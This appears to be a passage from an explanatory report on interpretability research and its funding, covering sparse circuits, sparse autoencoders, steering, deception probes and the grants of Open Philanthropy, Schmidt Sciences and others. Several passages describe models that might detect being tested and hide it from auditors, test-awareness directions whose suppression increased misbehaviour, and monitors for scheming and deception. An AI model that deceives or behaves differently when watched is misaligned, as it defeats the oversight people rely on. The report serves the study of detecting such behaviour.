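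The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needed nine connections. In it, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, then copies the type to the end of the text.

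Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside a second list, and therefore how many brackets to close, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Open Philanthropy wanted transparency to make it possible to predict how a model will behave in untested situations, and this is a small example.

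Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao described having to train a new model as a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits.

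Gao and colleagues would rather use sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. If this works on harder behaviours, models built to be easier to understand may be most valuable as tools for explaining existing dense models.

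The small circuits may be less faithful than they look. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then made up a nonsense task where the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 components with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten components for choosing the right pronoun. Pruning can apparently combine parts of a model into a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

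In a second test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences, so an auditor who trusted one of them would have predicted the opposite of what the model usually does.

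Drori blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. He had also set the removed components to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time and found that it could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models, including Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore seems to make a network more readable, but the figure of 16 is an unreliable measure of how much.

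### A larger interpretable model

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a model with about eight billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70m. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company says it can trace each token the model writes to the input, concepts that people understand and the training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

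Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a model in which an ordinary transformer processes the text. The model then expresses the transformer's final activations as a combination of concepts, and only this combination affects the choice of the next token. This avoids the huge amount of compute that sparse weights require, but makes much less of the computation readable. An auditor can see that the concept "legal advice" raised the score of a word, but the layers that determined that the concept applied are as hard to read as those of any other transformer. If the model could detect that it was being tested, the detection could happen in those layers, and the auditor might see only the harmless concepts that resulted.

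## The case for practical tests, and how other funders have chosen

Researchers who study features or build readable models usually measure progress by how much of a network they can explain, but such measures can be misleading. SAEs with nearly random directions scored almost as well for interpretability as normal ones, and pruning produced neat circuits that the model didn't use. People who hold the third view of transparency funding therefore judge a white-box method by whether it performs a practical task better than the best black-box method.

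### The two practical areas

Open Philanthropy suggested several such tasks for its starred area, white-box applications. One was steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. To make a model more truthful, researchers might take its average activations on honest answers, subtract the average on dishonest ones, and add the result to the model's activations at every token. Other tasks were getting a model to show its full ability in a test of dangerous skills, finding inputs that trigger bad behaviour, and erasing dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than training alone can.

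Applicants had to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for the task. If researchers steer a model to be more polite and it becomes politer, this doesn't show that steering is useful, because asking for politeness in the prompt might have worked just as well. The funder also wanted projects to fix in advance what data and access each method could use, and it allowed that a mixture of methods might beat either kind alone.

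Some researchers believe that steering generalises from a few examples better than prompting or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). Open Philanthropy wanted to test this belief and to find cases where the usual methods fail, such as when a model keeps concealing something after people tell it to be open. It expected existing techniques to fall short of many of these goals and welcomed studies of why they failed.

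Applicants working on activation monitoring had to compare a probe with a baseline, which was the same model fine-tuned as a classifier if they had plenty of labelled examples, or a model prompted to classify if they had few. A probe that did worse than the baseline could still be useful if adding it to the baseline improved the result.

The funder preferred probes that judge what a model is about to write over probes that classify what it reads. It was especially interested in detecting falsehoods, since an accurate lie detector would expose many other kinds of misbehaviour. It also wanted to know whether researchers could train probes on examples that the monitored model hadn't produced, which are much easier to make than real cases of misbehaviour. As of early 2025, it knew of no probe that had proved useful for realistic oversight.

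### How steering has compared with prompting

Open Philanthropy cited comparisons with mixed results for white-box methods. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered SAE features to reduce social bias and did no better than prompt engineering. Karvonen and colleagues had more success using SAE features to stop a model from writing a particular programming construct, which otherwise required long, detailed prompts.

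Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a very rare output. One fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the output. The other, importance sampling, favors inputs that are unusually likely to produce the output, then corrects for having oversampled them. If those inputs are 1,000 times as common in the sample as in normal use, each occurrence of the output counts as a thousandth of one. Importance sampling, which the funder classed as a black-box technique, gave better estimates.

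AxBench, a larger comparison by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, appeared about a week before the call opened. It compared ways to make two Gemma-2 models bring hundreds of concepts into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer full of the concept but impossible to read scored zero. Prompting averaged 0.89, the best fine-tuning method 0.74 and SAE steering 0.17.

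White-box methods did much better at detecting concepts. A detector made by subtracting the average activations when a concept is absent from the average when it is present scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A prompted model scored 0.93, and SAE features scored 0.70. The results therefore count against SAEs, and against steering where a prompt would work, but not against using activations to detect concepts.

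Even the verdict on SAE steering was partly too harsh. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed that many SAE features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Keeping only features that affect the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples, though still not better than prompting.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which Rohin Shah co-wrote. The team tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes did so almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its own training data, and probes using about 20 features did clearly worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the SAEs on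 chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

By December 2025 the team had adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) defines this as working directly on concrete safety problems with lightweight tools such as steering and probes, and checking progress on proxy tasks, instead of pursuing complete reverse-engineering. One of the team's examples came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found directions in the model's activations associated with being tested. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The auditors didn't need a complete list of the model's variables to do this, but they had to suspect in advance that the model could recognise a test.

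### Probes in real products

Probes have since achieved the practical successes that Open Philanthropy hoped for in its call. The month the call opened, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested a simple probe on deceptive answers from a large open model, Llama-3.3 70B. When the threshold was set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

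Suppose deception is rare, and only 100 of a million answers are deceptive. A probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 non-deceptive answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The probe would be more useful as a first filter, because a slower and more accurate monitor could then check about 10,000 answers instead of a million. The monitor would not check the five deceptive answers that the probe missed, which is why Open Philanthropy strongly emphasized probes that miss very little.

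Two companies reported systems of this kind in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described research behind the probes that now help detect misuse of the company's public models. Existing probes lost accuracy when real conversations differed from the training data, and fixing this took both better designs and more varied data. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* also combined probes with other classifiers. The system needed a fortieth of the computing power of the company's baseline classifier and wrongly refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

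These results answer the funder's complaint that probes had not proved useful for realistic oversight, but they mostly concern people misusing a model. A person can read a conversation and label it as an attempt at misuse. Reliable examples of a model lying are much harder to collect, because researchers have to know what the model takes to be true. The companies also had good commercial reasons to build cheap misuse filters themselves, so philanthropic money seems likely to add more if it goes to detecting a model's own deception.

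### Three calls compared

Open Philanthropy had already asked for interpretability research in 2021, in a call that Beckstead and Bergal ran. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for a pilot programme limited to deceptive behaviour. The three calls differ most in the proof they required.

| Call | Goal for interpretability | Proof of success | Grant size |
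|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Turn a whole trained network into algorithms that people can read | A genuine step towards understanding powerful models | Up to $1 million over up to two years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Seven directions, from toy models to monitoring | Different for each area; strong baselines for the two practical ones | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Detect deceptive behaviour in LLMs and steer models away from it | Better results than baselines without access to the weights | $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years |

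Interpretability was one of four directions in the 2021 call, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the description of it. Olah (2021) argued that testing and human feedback can deal with safety problems people anticipate, but not with ones nobody thought to test for. Programmers catch unexpected faults in ordinary software by reading the code, and auditors could do the same for AI if researchers could translate a network's weights into readable algorithms. He gave the example of CLIP, a model that links images and text, in which researchers had found neurons for pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive attributes, while most research on bias had looked only at a few categories such as race and gender.

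At the time nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier, where they had explained about 30% of the neurons. The largest circuit anyone had worked out contained about 50,000 parameters. The 2026 weight decomposition covered a model more than a thousand times that size, though with the serious gaps described earlier. Olah would also have accepted a network designed to be readable, provided it performed as well as existing ones and was as easy to train. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers fall far short of this.

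His argument is also the best objection to judging interpretability by practical tests. A comparison with a baseline needs a task whose right answer the researchers already know, so it favors methods that find problems people have already thought of. A method that could reveal unexpected problems might lose every such comparison. But a funder that uses no external test may pay for years of wrong explanations.

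Schmidt Sciences strongly favoured practical tests. Under its call, a model's words or actions are deceptive when they conflict with what the model represents as true or as the best thing to do. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a black-box monitor with the correct answer can spot the error. But the statement is deceptive only if the model represents Canberra as the capital, which access to its activations should help establish. Schmidt Sciences called supervised probing the best current method for detecting such behaviour, but acknowledged that no universal detector exists and that nobody can reliably steer a model to be completely truthful.

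Schmidt Sciences' pilot call excluded research on training SAEs unless applicants tested its effects on monitoring or steering. It also excluded adversarial robustness, capability elicitation and general-purpose auditing if the project didn't assess deception. Open Philanthropy had wanted some of this work in its starred area, so the pilot was much narrower than even the most practical part of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. But Schmidt Sciences was open to negative results that showed where black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering, and it said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

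Schmidt Sciences has a partial answer to Olah's objection. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must use interpretability tools to reveal deceptive behaviours that they don't know about in advance. The right answer is known, but hidden from the blue teams. The competition can't show that a tool would find a kind of problem the red teams hadn't thought of.

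### How large the sums are

The $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend was a small part of its budget. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and said it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, the technical AI safety team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025. The planned $40 million is equivalent to about a quarter of that.

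The gap has since widened. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. The funder says staff time is the main limit on its work. This probably favours large grants over open calls, since somebody has to read and assess the proposal even for a $50,000 project.

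Other funders are smaller, and most of them support far more than interpretability. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project with partners and has £27 million available for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and produced 60 grants, in fields from mathematics to economics. That range suggests that good applicants for safety funding were not confined to the places philanthropists already knew.

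An industry-backed fund gave over $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, was to build black-box monitors for scheming. Funding this work strengthens the baseline that white-box methods have to beat.

Some donors choose people instead of setting a test. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* explains why Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, recommended supporting Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Longview looked at their track record, asked how they would use the money and consulted other researchers. This approach suits research whose results nobody can specify in advance, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people consulted.

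Private investment in interpretability has also grown. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, raised $150 million in February 2026, nearly four times the call's planned budget. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own interpretability teams but don't publish what they spend on them, so outsiders can't calculate philanthropy's share of the field's funding. Investors and AI companies have more reason to pay for methods that improve a product than for benchmarks or negative results that everybody can use.

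### Which transparency grants came from the call

Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown of the call's grants by cluster. Open Philanthropy's public grant list gave each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not the call or research area it came from. Tracing the money therefore depends on descriptions of individual grants, few of which mention the call.

Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, received a $1.1 million grant for collaborations with outside researchers. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund much of Open Philanthropy's giving, records the grant as money from the call, but the grant description covers technical safety in general. Ohio State's *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025) reports two more grants from the call, without amounts. One is for research on agents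 that operate computers, and the other is for research on the limits of transformers, including the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. The transformer research could involve studying the model's internals, but the announcement doesn't mention this.

The clearest interpretability award from around the time of the call is a $743,500 gift to Stanford University in April 2025 for research led by Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* (2026) reproduces the funder's description, which doesn't mention the call. The call offered gifts to universities, so the award could have come from it, though the date is early, about two months after the call opened.

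The gift's subject proves little, because Open Philanthropy had funded interpretability long before the call. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) and the related grants it lists show three awards, totaling $1.77 million, for work in David Bau's laboratory. Another AxBench co-author, Atticus Geiger, led a group that received $737,000 in September 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024).

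Two later awards also match the transparency areas without naming the call. In June 2025 Emma Pierson at UC Berkeley received $499,597 over three years to look for properties of prompts that cause harmful answers (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*, 2025). Her method uses SAEs to find features in text that predict an outcome, then has an LLM describe them as hypotheses in plain language. In her earlier work, it linked words about quick service to better restaurant reviews. The project serves the starred area's aim of finding inputs that trigger bad behaviour. But the SAE analyses the prompts, so the method can work without access to the internals of the model that gives the harmful answers.

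The other award, $270,000 to Sarah Wiegreffe, is close to the area on externalizing reasoning. According to the University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), her team will measure how much written reasoning models need as problems get harder, and how much of that reasoning a supervisor must see to monitor the models. The team also plans to disable some internal pathways during training so that a model has to write out its steps.

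A $371,000 grant to Oxford shows how hard it is to sort the awards by cluster. University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* describes a project that trains models to resist harmful internal states, limiting the search to states that real inputs could produce. Open Philanthropy's guide suggested almost the same project under adversarial machine learning, even though the work depends on access to activations. The Stanford, Berkeley and Maryland awards total about $1.5 million, which is less than 4% of the planned $40 million even if all three came from the call. The public record is therefore far too incomplete to show how much the funder spent on transparency.
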